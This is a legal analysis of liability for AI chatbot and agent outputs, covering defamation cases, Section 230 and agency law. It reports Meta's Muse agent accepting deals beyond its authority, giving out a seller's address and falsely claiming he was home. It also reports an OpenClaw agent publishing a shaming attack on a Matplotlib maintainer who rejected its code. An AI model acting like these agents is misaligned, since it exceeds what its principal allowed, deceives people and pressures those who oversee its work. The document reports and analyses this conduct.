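Finally, Walters had admitted under questioning that he had suffered no actual damage. He had also never asked for a retraction, which ruled out punitive damages.

This case was about as weak as they come, since the reader was sceptical, nobody republished the statement and the plaintiff suffered no loss, so the ruling gives developers less protection than the result suggests. Goldman also sees a problem with the standard of care, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard and will usually meet it, while a smaller developer might not.

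The judgment offers operators even less reassurance. AEI's article argues that a claimant would have better odds against a newspaper that prints a chatbot's output than against the company that makes the chatbot, because a journalist who relies on a tool known to invent facts is careless. The food bank is closer to the newspaper. OpenAI warns the director that output may be wrong, but readers of the charity's account never see those warnings. Better warnings from the developer also make it harder for an operator to justify letting the software publish unchecked.

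### Why the German and Georgian courts differed

Part of the answer is that Campact wanted xAI to stop making the claim, while Walters wanted money. In Germany, a claimant who seeks this kind of injunction does not have to prove fault. LG München I (2026) stated this rule in a similar case against Google on 28 May 2026. Walters's claim for damages, which Cason rejected, required fault, as a German claim for damages normally would. Even if xAI had shown that it led the industry in preventing false statements, that would not have been a defence to Campact's application.

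The courts also considered different readers. Cason looked at one journalist who had used ChatGPT before and had just read several warnings, while the Hamburg judges looked at the average user of X, who sees a confident reply with sources attached. Campact might well have persuaded an American judge that Grok's post stated a fact. But it would then have had to prove that xAI was at fault, without knowing anything about how xAI tests Grok.

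The Munich judgment addresses the disclaimer argument much more fully than the Hamburg order because Google contested the case. Two related publishing companies complained about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above ordinary search results. When someone searched for one company's name together with the German word for a fraud scheme, a combination that Google's search box suggested, the overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It also connected the publishers with unrelated firms. Its first listed source was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

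Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, that sensible users could check the links, and that everybody knows not to trust AI output blindly. The court ruled that the overview was Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure, it made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, and only Google controlled the AI and its algorithms. The chance to check a statement does not excuse the person who made it, just as an accurate article on page five does not excuse a false headline. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value to Google if people treated the overviews as unreliable and checked every link.

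They also worried that if Google weren't responsible for the accusation, nobody would be. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, because the accusation had never appeared on those pages.

The Munich court did not decide what effect a prominent warning of unreliability would have had, because it found no warning in the overview itself. It also left open whether Google's duty to check begins only when somebody complains, because the publishers had complained in February, by email and through Google's own form. *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reports that the court granted most of what the publishers asked for and that Google announced it would appeal. German courts are not reacting uniformly. ADVANT Beiten summarises an earlier Frankfurt decision in more cautious terms, as holding that liability for AI Overviews is not excluded in principle.

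An American in the baker's position would also find it harder to get the post removed. German courts can order a false post removed within weeks, but because of the First Amendment, American courts rarely restrain speech before a trial. He would have to hope the charity removed the post voluntarily, or sue for damages and prove fault.

### Wolf River Electric and the missing harm

Unlike Walters, who had lost nothing, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, can point to cancelled contracts. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were pulling out. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers blamed Google searches, where they had read that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River. Its executives found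 the claim in the AI text at the top of Google's results, and the search box also suggested a settlement when they typed the company's name. They tried Google's correction tools without success, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), and sued in March 2025.

Google's public response was that mistakes can happen with any new technology and that it had acted quickly once it knew of this one. In court, it first tried to move the case from Minnesota state court to federal court, which large companies often prefer. Google was entitled to the move if it asked in time, but in January 2026 the federal judge Jeffrey Bryan found that it had asked too late and sent the case back. *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026) explains that an earlier letter from Wolf River, claiming more than $24 million, already contained the information Google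 needed to request the move. The ruling decides only which court will hear the dispute over liability.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) considers Wolf River's case much stronger because of its economic losses. The company may also find it easier to prove fault. If a court treats it as a private business, it needs to prove only negligence, and its failed attempts to get a correction would help show that. It would still have to show what Google should have done. The baker's case is similar on a smaller scale, if he can find customers who stopped coming because of the food bank's reply.

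### Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has brought two suits. In the first, he alleged that Meta's chatbot falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. A settlement sets no legal precedent, but it shows other claimants that suing can be worthwhile.

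In October 2025, Starbuck sued Google in Delaware for $15 million. His complaint lists 22 outputs from August to October of that year, including claims that he had sexually assaulted several women, raped a minor and shot a man in the leg. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports that Google argued Starbuck had misused its tools to make them hallucinate and could not name anyone who was misled. Google did not argue that any of the claims were true.

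On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Much of the ruling follows from the lenient standard at this stage, when a Delaware judge accepts the allegations as true and asks only whether the claimant could conceivably win.

To show publication, Starbuck relied partly on two people who had asked him about things they had read in Google's AI output, and on an answer from the AI that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe the AI when his whole case was that it was unreliable. Adams declined to assume that the AI was always wrong and let the allegation stand. She also held that Delaware law, unlike the test Google took from *Walters*, does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

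Adams left the effect of Google's disclaimers for later because the complaint didn't mention them and Google's motion didn't establish who had seen which warning. She distinguished *Walters* because Cason had decided that case after both sides had gathered evidence. The comparison should worry Starbuck as well as Google, because Walters also survived an attempt to dismiss his suit, in January 2024, according to a brief in the Superior Court of Gwinnett County (2025). He then lost once the court looked at the evidence.

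Starbuck is a public figure for the purposes of the motion, so he needs to show actual malice. One of his two theories again relies on the AI's own output, this time a supposed admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams allowed this theory too, but it seems unlikely to survive the next stage, because a language model writes a plausible continuation of a prompt and has no special access to its developers' motives.

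His other theory, that people at Google knew about the falsehoods, is much better. He complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and corresponded with one of its employees. His letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. If the letters identified the falsehoods and the right people at Google read them, those people may have known that the system was making false accusations and let it continue. He must prove that the individuals responsible for the publication knew, because a company can't have actual malice in the abstract. Adams noted that there is little case law on who those individuals are when software writes the statement, and she declined to rule out the legal department.

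Claims Journal (2026) observed that the judge left the novel questions undecided. Google had assumed, for the motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. The case now moves to the exchange of evidence, where Starbuck will have to find the two readers he has not named and Google will have to disclose what it did with his letters.

A newer case in Illinois is also mainly about notice. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, apparently confusing him with a killer in the same story. In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the suit proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene amended the suit on 14 October, alleging that the false claims continued into late September, long after he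 had told Google about them.

Complaints therefore matter more to operators than almost anything else in these cases. A small charity cannot test a language model the way OpenAI can, but it can read its messages, take down a false post the same day and correct the files that produced it. A claimant would find it very hard to prove actual malice against a charity that did this, and somewhat hard to prove negligence.

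### Whether Section 230 covers a model's own text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is why Americans can rarely sue a platform over what its users write. It bars courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information counts as a content provider. If an ordinary user defames the baker on X, the baker can sue the user but not X.

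Section 230 protects a company from liability for text its own model writes only if that text comes from "another" content provider. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer argue that it does not, and the statute's wording favours them. ChatGPT, not a user or a website, produced the accusation that Walters had embezzled money, and OpenAI was at least partly responsible for developing what ChatGPT produces. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2024) gives the example of its co-author Mark Lemley, a law professor, about whom an older version of ChatGPT falsely generated the claim that a court had found him liable for stealing trade secrets. The paper attributes such falsehoods to the way the models work rather than to bad source material, which makes it difficult to blame them on another content provider. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested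 that text an AI generates goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content, though his remark does not bind any court.

The argument for Section 230 protection is that a model learns from text other people wrote and responds to prompts other people type. American courts have applied Section 230 to search engines that shorten and rearrange material from websites, and to neutral tools that users misuse. A company could argue that its model is a more elaborate tool of this kind. The argument is strongest where the user supplied most of the content, for instance by typing out a defamatory story and asking Grok to tidy it up, or where the system quotes a web page nearly word for word. A policy argument also supports protection, since developers who could be sued over every error might block all questions about real people.

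A court could reasonably protect the quoted sentence but not the invented one that follows it. This would be fair, but it would take a lot of work to apply. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* predicts that courts will have to work through low-level technical details that significantly affect liability. But those details hardly matter when an accusation is invented, and the argument against protecting it is clearly better.

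OpenAI and Google seem to doubt that Section 230 protects them in these suits. None of the three reasons for OpenAI's victory in *Walters* involved Section 230, nor did any of Google's three arguments for dismissal in *Starbuck*.

Section 230 can produce odd results within a single thread on X. If a user posts a lie about the baker and Grok adds another in reply, Section 230 protects the platform from a claim over the user's post but probably doesn't protect xAI from a claim over Grok's. It also protects a third person who merely reposts Grok's reply, because that person is a "user" passing on someone else's information.

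The shield would cover X for the bakery reply because the food bank's agent, not X, supplied the words. X's terms also make users responsible for their agents. The shield would probably not cover the food bank, whose persona file and memory notes helped produce the accusation. The model's developer probably couldn't rely on it either, though the baker would still have to prove that the developer was at fault. In practice he would sue the food bank, which he can identify because its name is on the account. The Matplotlib maintainer whom an agent attacked did not have that advantage, because the agent's operator was anonymous.

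## Meta's Muse agent writing as a seller on Facebook Marketplace

An agent can also commit its operator to a deal. In September 2026 Meta's agent Muse accepted an offer in a seller's name, gave a stranger the seller's home address and told the stranger that the seller was home when he was out. The dispute was over a used keyboard and is unlikely to reach a court, but it is useful for explaining agency law because a human assistant could have made each of these mistakes.

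Muse is a personal assistant that runs on Meta's computers and keeps working after the user closes the app. According to *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own, Shares Seller's Address* (Kanchwala, 2026), Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September. Meta says it can browse the web, fill out forms, make purchases and negotiate. Sellers on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's service for second-hand goods, already had a simpler tool that uses AI to reply to buyers' questions, which Meta (2026) announced in March. In the same announcement, Meta put the number of new listings in the United States and Canada at more than 3.5 million a day, so even a rare mistake would affect many people.

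### The keyboard sale in Toronto

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, listed the keyboard in late September and let Muse manage his listings for a day as an experiment. Muse accepted a buyer's offer. Kanchwala gives the price as C$15, and TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* quotes Robb calling it "a lowball price". When the buyer asked for the address, Muse gave it to him and agreed to a pickup.

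The buyer arrived late that night. Robb was out and didn't know about the visit, but Muse messaged him from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!" The Guardian later reviewed the messages. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's findings, the buyer waited outside for about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

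The buyer then gave Robb a negative rating. Kanchwala reports that Muse acknowledged the error only after the rating, when it apologised in the chat and offered to arrange another pickup. Robb learned what had happened from Muse after the buyer had left, and told it not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him. He posted screenshots on Threads, Meta's text-based social network, and by 28 September people were urging each other to delete the app. Robb and the buyer eventually made amends, according to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026).

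### What Robb allowed and what the setting covered

Robb had asked Muse to handle questions about the keyboard and had given it his building's address as the pickup location. When Muse requested permission to send Marketplace messages, he chose "Allow Always". He assumed that it would still check with him before accepting an offer or inviting anyone over.

After reviewing the activity with Meta, Robb said he had learned that his permission covered a reply template containing his address. An updated version of Grantham-Philips's article describes it as a broader template for responding to prospective buyers. Robb had assumed that answering questions and inviting a stranger to his home required separate permissions, but a single permission covered both.

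David Singleton, an executive in Meta's AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave the company's first public response on X. He wrote that Meta had looked into similar reports before and consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked properly for permission. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, declined to take a side at that stage because neither the screenshots nor Singleton's remark showed which permissions Robb had given. After the review, Singleton said it had found "no breach of privacy controls".

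He may well be right about that, but Robb was objecting to how much a single tap had allowed. EconoTimes reports that Meta describes separate checks for some steps, including sending email and making purchases. Marketplace replies went out under the permission Robb had already given. Yet a reply can accept an offer, give out a home address or set an appointment, any of which may matter more than a small purchase. Meta seems to have sorted actions by the channel they went through instead of by their effect on the user.

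Robb says Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer. This would help sellers understand what they are agreeing to, but a separate approval for giving out an address would protect them better, because people tend to tap through prompts. Neither change would have helped with Robb's other problem. He had set a minimum price for a second item, and Muse seemingly suggested to a buyer that he would take C$100 less. (Grantham-Philips writes "$100" without specifying the currency.) Meta acknowledged that error but didn't explain it.

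Another user, Inc. magazine columnist Jason Aten, reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including private messages, without his permission. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the feature was "entirely opt-in" and that a user would have to turn on both an Apple security setting and a connector inside Muse. Aten said he had done neither. In early October, Apple announced new controls on what agents can access on a Mac, without naming Meta. People were still concerned about what user data Muse may be accessing when Meta launched it in Britain in November, according to *Meta expands Muse to the U.K.* (Hutchinson, 2026).

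### Whether Muse had actual authority

If a human assistant had sent the messages, a court would first look for actual authority. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which is American but close to Canadian common law on this point, that depends on what the assistant could reasonably believe the principal wanted, given what the principal had said and done. Robb's assumption that Muse would check with him first would therefore help him little unless something he said or did conveyed it.

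A court could apply this test to Muse without deciding whether Muse has beliefs, by asking how a reasonable person in its position would have understood its instructions. Under the Restatement, that is how to judge an agent's belief when the agent doesn't know what the principal meant.

The answer differs from message to message. Robb had supplied the address as the pickup location, so a reasonable assistant would think she could give it to a buyer who had agreed to collect. It is less clear whether she could agree to a price. "Handle the inquiries" might mean only answering questions, or it might include closing a sale, and Robb's minimum for the other item suggests that he expected some haggling. It would not be absurd for an assistant to accept a low offer to get rid of a cheap keyboard, but she would be expected to call Robb before accepting one for a car.

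The appointment is harder to defend. A sensible assistant would check that someone would be home before inviting a buyer over at night, and she certainly wouldn't think her employer wanted her to say he was there when she had no idea. Permission to send messages doesn't extend to false ones. So even on a generous reading of "Allow Always", Muse probably had authority for the address and possibly for the price, but not for "Yep, I'm here!"

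Robb's position is much stronger on the second item. He had set a minimum and Muse went below it, so it clearly acted without actual authority.

### Whether the buyer could hold Robb to the deal

Robb might still be bound by the sale even if Muse lacked actual authority to make it. A buyer who can rely on apparent authority isn't affected by limits the seller set in private. A shop is usually bound when its sales assistant gives a discount that the manager had forbidden, and the manager has to take it up with the assistant. By the same logic, a buyer who accepted C$100 below Robb's secret minimum would have a good argument that there was a sale.

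The doctrine assumes, though, that the outsider knows he is dealing with somebody's agent. A buyer who doesn't know this has no belief about what the agent may do, and the keyboard buyer had every reason to think he was writing to Robb. The messages came from Robb's account, were about Robb's listing, and were written in the first person. Reports of the sale mention no label that would have told him otherwise.

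Ordinary contract law applies instead. Courts in both countries judge agreement by how a reasonable person would read what the parties wrote, regardless of what either privately intended, and they don't require formal language. In 2023 a Saskatchewan judge held a farming company to a flax contract because its owner had answered a text message with a thumbs-up emoji, and ordered the company to pay about C$82,000. The word "Deal" sent from Robb's account would be a clearer sign of agreement than the emoji was.

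On balance, Robb was probably bound to sell the keyboard at the agreed price, even though he hadn't written the message himself. He normally wouldn't be bound by a message sent by a thief who had taken his phone. But Robb connected Muse to the account so that it could write to buyers for him, which is closer to handing a friend his unlocked phone and telling him to deal with the messages.

This would have cost Robb very little. A buyer who doesn't get the goods can usually claim the difference between their market value and the agreed price, which for a C$15 keyboard might be less than the bus fare. The wasted journey fits better under negligent misrepresentation, the claim that succeeded against Air Canada, because the buyer relied on a false statement when he kept waiting. The buyer would still have to show that a private seller owed him a duty of care. The negative rating was a quicker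 penalty than either claim, and it went to Robb, not to Muse or Meta.

Under the rule of ratification, a principal who learns of an unauthorised deal and then accepts it is also bound, as though he had approved it from the start. If Robb had written the next morning to say that the keyboard was ready for collection, he could hardly have claimed afterwards that Muse had no power to sell it. An operator who reads the log and finds a deal he doesn't want should therefore tell the other side promptly.

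The food bank would have a better defence than Robb, because apparent authority depends heavily on what people ordinarily expect from someone in the agent's position. A wholesaler might write to the food bank's account, "I can do you a pallet of tinned tomatoes, usual trade price, yes?" and the agent might reply, "Yes please, see you Thursday!" Charities don't normally buy stock through their social media accounts, so a careful wholesaler would ring the director before loading the van. A Marketplace seller's account, by contrast, exists to make sales. An operator can reduce the risk of being bound by saying on the profile what the account can't agree to.

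### Electronic agents in American and Canadian statutes

Legislatures dealt with part of this problem more than twenty-five years ago, when businesses began to trade through automated ordering systems. Muse easily fits the definition of an electronic agent in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every American state except New York has adopted. The Act defines an electronic agent as a computer program, or other automated means, used independently to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing it.

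Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form one, for instance when the individual does something he knows will cause the program to complete the transaction. This is only an example, so the section does not seem to require the individual to know that he is dealing with a program. The contract's terms depend on whatever other law applies to it.

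The section therefore prevents Robb's most obvious argument, that no human on his side agreed to the sale. The drafters' official comment explains that the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". That made sense for the ordering systems of 1999, which companies typically set up for their own purposes. But Meta programmed Muse and Robb only used it, and the problem arose somewhere between the programming and the use.

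Section 14 also provides only that a contract "may be formed", so it doesn't make every such contract binding on the operator. Another section of UETA attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' comment counts the acts of the person's electronic agent, which it describes as a tool. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects contracts made through electronic agents only where the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A seller whose agent had broken an explicit price limit could argue that the action was not attributable to him, but he would have difficulty because a person who uses a tool is generally responsible for what it does, and the buyer couldn't have known about the limit.

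The drafters anticipated something like Muse. They wrote that artificial intelligence might one day produce electronic agents able to "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to interpret the definition accordingly. They did not indicate whether greater autonomy should make the operator more or less responsible.

Robb lives in Ontario, so Canadian law would probably govern his sale. Most Canadian provinces based their statutes on another 1999 model law, the Uniform Electronic Commerce Act, while Quebec has its own civil law and a separate statute. Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act, 2000 provides that an electronic agent can form a contract with an individual or another electronic agent. Unlike section 14 of UETA, it doesn't state that a contract can form without anyone knowing of the deal, but under its definition, an electronic agent responds without an individual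 reviewing the response at the time. More importantly, Ontario's Act has no general attribution rule like UETA's, so a Canadian court would have to decide under the common law whether Muse's message counted as Robb's. The court would probably reach the same result as under UETA, though less directly.

Both statutes protect an individual who makes an error, such as typing 100 instead of 10, while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. He can escape the consequences if the program gave him no chance to correct the error and he promptly reports it. Neither statute gives equivalent protection to an operator whose own agent makes the error. He has to rely on the general law of mistake, which may help him if the buyer knew the price was wrong and tried to take advantage of it. C$15 is a low price for a used keyboard, but it wouldn't alert a buyer to a malfunction.

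### Whether software can be an agent in law

None of these statutes makes a program an agent under agency law. The term "electronic agent" refers to a kind of tool. The Restatement goes further by requiring both parties to be persons, which excludes anything that can't hold rights and owe obligations. Its commentary describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction unexpectedly.

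Some scholars think the law should drop the requirement that an agent be a legal person. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued that agency law offers the best account of contracts made by software, because it can distinguish what the operator authorised from what outsiders could reasonably believe it had authorised. They pointed out that Roman law allowed enslaved people to make contracts that bound their owners, even though it did not recognise them as legal persons. So a rule that lets one being's acts bind another doesn't logically require the first to be a legal person.

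Agency law creates three sets of obligations, and software can create only one of them, the principal's obligations to the outsider. A human agent also owes duties to the principal and has to compensate him for breaking his instructions. If she makes a deal without authority, she may have to compensate the outsider too, because acting for someone implies a promise that she is entitled to. If Robb's niece had sold the second item for C$100 too little, he could at least in theory have asked her for the money. Muse has no money, and no court could order it to pay. Applying agency law to software therefore leaves the operator with a principal's burdens but no agent from whom he can recover his losses.

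One way around this problem would be to treat Meta as the agent, acting through its software. Meta is a legal person and can consent, and it knows far more about Muse than any seller does. It would then owe Robb the loyalty that a human broker owes a client. This approach has some appeal when a company promises to negotiate on your behalf. But a court would need to find that Meta had agreed to act for Robb and under his control, rather than just supplied him with a product. Meta warns on its help pages that Muse can "make mistakes or take unexpected actions", which reads more like a manufacturer's warning than an agent's promise to act for a client.

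Muse's loyalty could become a practical issue fairly soon. Kanchwala notes that Meta's materials described Muse messaging sellers to negotiate lower prices, so both people in a sale might be using it. UETA would let the two copies of Muse make a contract. A human agent representing both buyer and seller would need informed consent from each, and tapping "Allow Always" probably does not amount to that.

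In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, uses agency law and the economic theory of why people who act for others often serve them badly to identify what can go wrong with AI agents. His argument doesn't depend on software being a legal agent. He describes three risks: the agent knows things that the principal doesn't, it has discretion that nobody defined precisely, and it may serve somebody else's interests. All three were present in the keyboard sale. Robb didn't know that a visit had been arranged, his instruction left the price open, and the company that built Muse also runs the marketplace. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work on AI agents, so he calls for new technical and legal infrastructure so that outsiders can see what agents are doing and people can be held liable.

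A sceptic could answer that the comparison then adds very little. The economic theory is about people with interests of their own, who respond to pay and punishment, and the law is about people who can owe duties. Without those interests and duties, "Muse was disloyal to Robb" just means that the product served him badly, which the law on defective products and misleading advertising can already handle. Ferguson also worries that talk of independent actors distracts from the companies behind them. These are serious points, but Kolt's framework is good at showing where to look. A product law claim would be about whether Muse was defective, while asking about discretion, as Kolt does, leads straight to the scope of "Allow Always", which is where this sale went wrong.

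Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, are more wary of the comparison. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), they argued that AI agents should not have legal personhood however human they seem, that people are responsible for what agents do, and that the ordinary ways programs control each other's access can prevent a great deal of harm. Their later article on agency law treats its rules as a guide for engineers. If the law expects a human agent to stay within her authority and keep her principal informed, designers should build programs to do the same. For Muse, this might mean code that blocks any offer below the seller's minimum and notifies the seller as soon as Muse agrees to a pickup. Both safeguards are easy to build and would have prevented most of what happened to Robb.

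But a design guide doesn't settle who should pay when the design fails, and it only works if developers choose to follow it. Meta had built separate permission checks for purchases and email, but still treated an invitation to someone's home as an ordinary reply. A legal rule can deal afterwards with harms that engineers didn't foresee and so couldn't block. Desai and Riedl could fairly say that they never meant to replace liability. Their approach would have helped Robb more than a lawsuit, although a lawsuit would do more for a buyer with a real loss.

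### Liv, an agent in other people's group chats

The keyboard buyer was a stranger, but an agent can also write to its operator's friends, who know him well and may depend on what it tells them. Leonardo Borges, a software developer in Sydney, built such an agent, called Liv, on Anthropic's model Claude and put it into his own WhatsApp and Signal groups for two months. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes what happened, using Borges's own record and structured interviews with twelve people from the groups.

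Liv had a picture, a phone number and a personality modelled on Borges's messages and humour. It once rang a restaurant, corrected the hostess when she misheard the name and booked a table in three minutes. In a Portuguese-speaking group, a friend was hurt that Liv hadn't reacted to a photo of her baby. Borges and Gill think that features like a phone number and a place in the group lead people to treat an agent as somebody rather than something, whatever the model's abilities. They can't separate the effect of the phone number from that of the jokes, because they had only one agent and its builder was studying himself and his friends. They leave controlled experiments to later work. The friend's reaction to Liv's silence does show that a person can hold an agent to human standards in an ordinary chat.

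Unlike Muse in the keyboard sale, Liv appeared under its own name, so readers knew that a machine was involved, but they might still not know whose decision they were reading. If Liv writes, "Leo can't come on Saturday," Borges may have dictated the sentence, approved a draft of it, or told Liv weeks ago to decline anything that clashes with his calendar. Liv may also have guessed from an old entry, or another member of the group may have tricked it into writing the message. A friend would see the same message in each case. Borges and Gill list "delegation legibility", roughly how well other people can tell what the owner has handed over, among the four problems that they think agents bring into group chats.

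Apparent authority fits Liv better than Muse, because the friends can see that an agent is speaking for someone. If Liv told them that Borges would pay for a holiday cabin and they booked it, they could point out that he had let it arrange things in front of them for months. He might reply that everyone knows such programs make mistakes, but that defence would be weaker from the man who built the agent, gave it his sense of humour and added it to the group.

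Borges and Gill are more concerned with what the agent takes in than with what it sends out. They distinguish consent to an agent being in a chat from consent to it processing what people write there. The mother could see that Liv was in the group, but not that her son's picture might now be in a memory store that belonged to one member and that she couldn't check. In Grantham-Philips's article, Veronica Rivera, who studies privacy at Georgia Tech, makes the same point about assistants like Muse: an agent that reads your inbox also reads what your friends sent you. Robb tapped a button before Muse used his address. If a friend had once sent him her address, Muse might have stored it too, without ever asking her.

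## The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer, and its anonymous operator

Scott Shambaugh is an engineer who volunteers as a maintainer of Matplotlib, reviewing the changes other people propose to its code. In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on his character after he rejected its code. Its operator came forward six days later, without giving a name. The keyboard buyer could complain to Robb, and Campact could take xAI to court, because each knew whose account had misled people, but Shambaugh had nobody to complain to.

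### The rejected code and the attack

The agent ran on OpenClaw and had its own account on GitHub, the site where Matplotlib's developers work. On 10 February it proposed a small change that it claimed would make one operation 36% faster, according to Longterm Wiki. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the proposal responded to an issue with the label "Good first issue", which marks tasks for beginners.

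In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four posts, Shambaugh explains that he had prepared this task himself. He had found the possible improvement, described the solution and measured the gain, which took him longer than making the change would have. He did this so that a newcomer could learn on something small with the maintainers' help, and an agent would gain nothing lasting from that. Matplotlib also requires a human in the loop for new code, to spare its volunteers some of the work of reviewing it. So he closed the request. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

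The agent researched Shambaugh, published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping, and linked to it under the closed request. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that he described the post as using the language of oppression. He says it also contained invented facts, and he took it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

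The agent later published an apology. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* reports that the agent deleted the attack, but Shambaugh says it stayed up.

About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. People who had read his account or the whole GitHub discussion were less likely to side with the agent. Shambaugh doesn't think the people who did were foolish, because the post was persuasive and checking every claim in it would have taken far more work than reading it.

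### What the operator had set up

In a statement on the agent's blog, the operator described the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The operator ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts so that the agent couldn't leak their personal data. They also switched between models from several providers, and Shambaugh reports that as a result no one company saw everything the agent was doing. These precautions protected the operator but not the people the agent might write about.

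The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific projects and submit the fixes. The operator told it to schedule its own checks for mentions and to answer comments. They also told it to blog often, so that they could read about its work there instead of getting messages from it. They described their part as "five to ten word replies with min supervision", such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent told them about a comment on its code, they usually said something like "you respond, dont ask me".

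That message is worse for the operator than neglect would be. Like the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested, this one seems to have checked in with its operator, who told it to stop checking in.

The operator wrote that they had not told the agent to attack Shambaugh's profile and had not read the post before it went up. Between those two denials they wrote, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that they left out a "not". When the agent reported that people were criticising it, the operator replied, "you should act more professional". They left it running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub to keep its account online as a public record. By the time of his fourth post, the account was no longer active.

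The operator also published the persona file. It tells the agent that it is important and "a scientific programming God", and that it should have strong opinions, call things out, support free speech and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The file has a few restraints, including "Charm over cruelty" and a rule against being an asshole or leaking private information, which is followed by "Everything else is fair game". The published version lacks OpenClaw's default line telling the agent that it is not the user's voice, and it does not tell the agent to ask before posting.

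Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt that gets around its safety training. This file was a page of plain English with no instruction to harm anyone.

### Shambaugh's odds, and the logs that could settle them

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own. He estimates a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack, or expected it and approved, and a 5% chance that a person posing as an agent wrote it by hand or got it from a chatbot.

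His evidence that the agent acted on its own starts with timing. The code request, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the agent published researched posts of about 1,000 words back to back, faster than a person could have written them. The posts' style is typical of a language model, while the operator's statement rambles more and has spelling mistakes. The statement also has curly apostrophes, which suggests that someone wrote it in a word processor, while the agent's posts have straight ones. The agent had also commented on GitHub that its operator corrected it only after the incident. It apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if a troll were controlling it.

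Most of this shows that a machine wrote the words, so it is strong evidence against a person posing as the agent. It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone told the machine to write them. A one-line message telling the agent to blog about how unfairly Shambaugh had treated it could have produced the same prose at the same speed.

Shambaugh fairly presents the case that a person directed the attack. The operator is anonymous, gave a half-hearted apology, and could have invented both the statement and the persona file. They could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours. They may have wanted attention. Someone launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency token an hour or two after the story spread widely, although Shambaugh suspects it was opportunists with no connection to the agent. He also considers whether a person was posing as the agent. He notes that no agent was known to have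 done this before, and cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

Pixel Envy's writer thought the affair would probably turn out to be a mixture of generated text and human intervention. The 20% estimate for a directed attack looks a little low, because the main evidence against one is the word of the operator, who has the most to lose by admitting it. Shambaugh later called the hands-off account "more probable than not" in an interview with the Casualty Actuarial Society, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, and that wording is easier to defend than a figure.

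Even if the agent acted alone, the operator may have written its persona file to be combative, or the agent may have made it so by editing it, as OpenClaw's default file invites agents to do. Shambaugh suspects a bit of both. The operator claimed not to know when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added. The free speech line contains the misspelling "1st ammendment", which suggests a person wrote it, since language models rarely misspell words like that.

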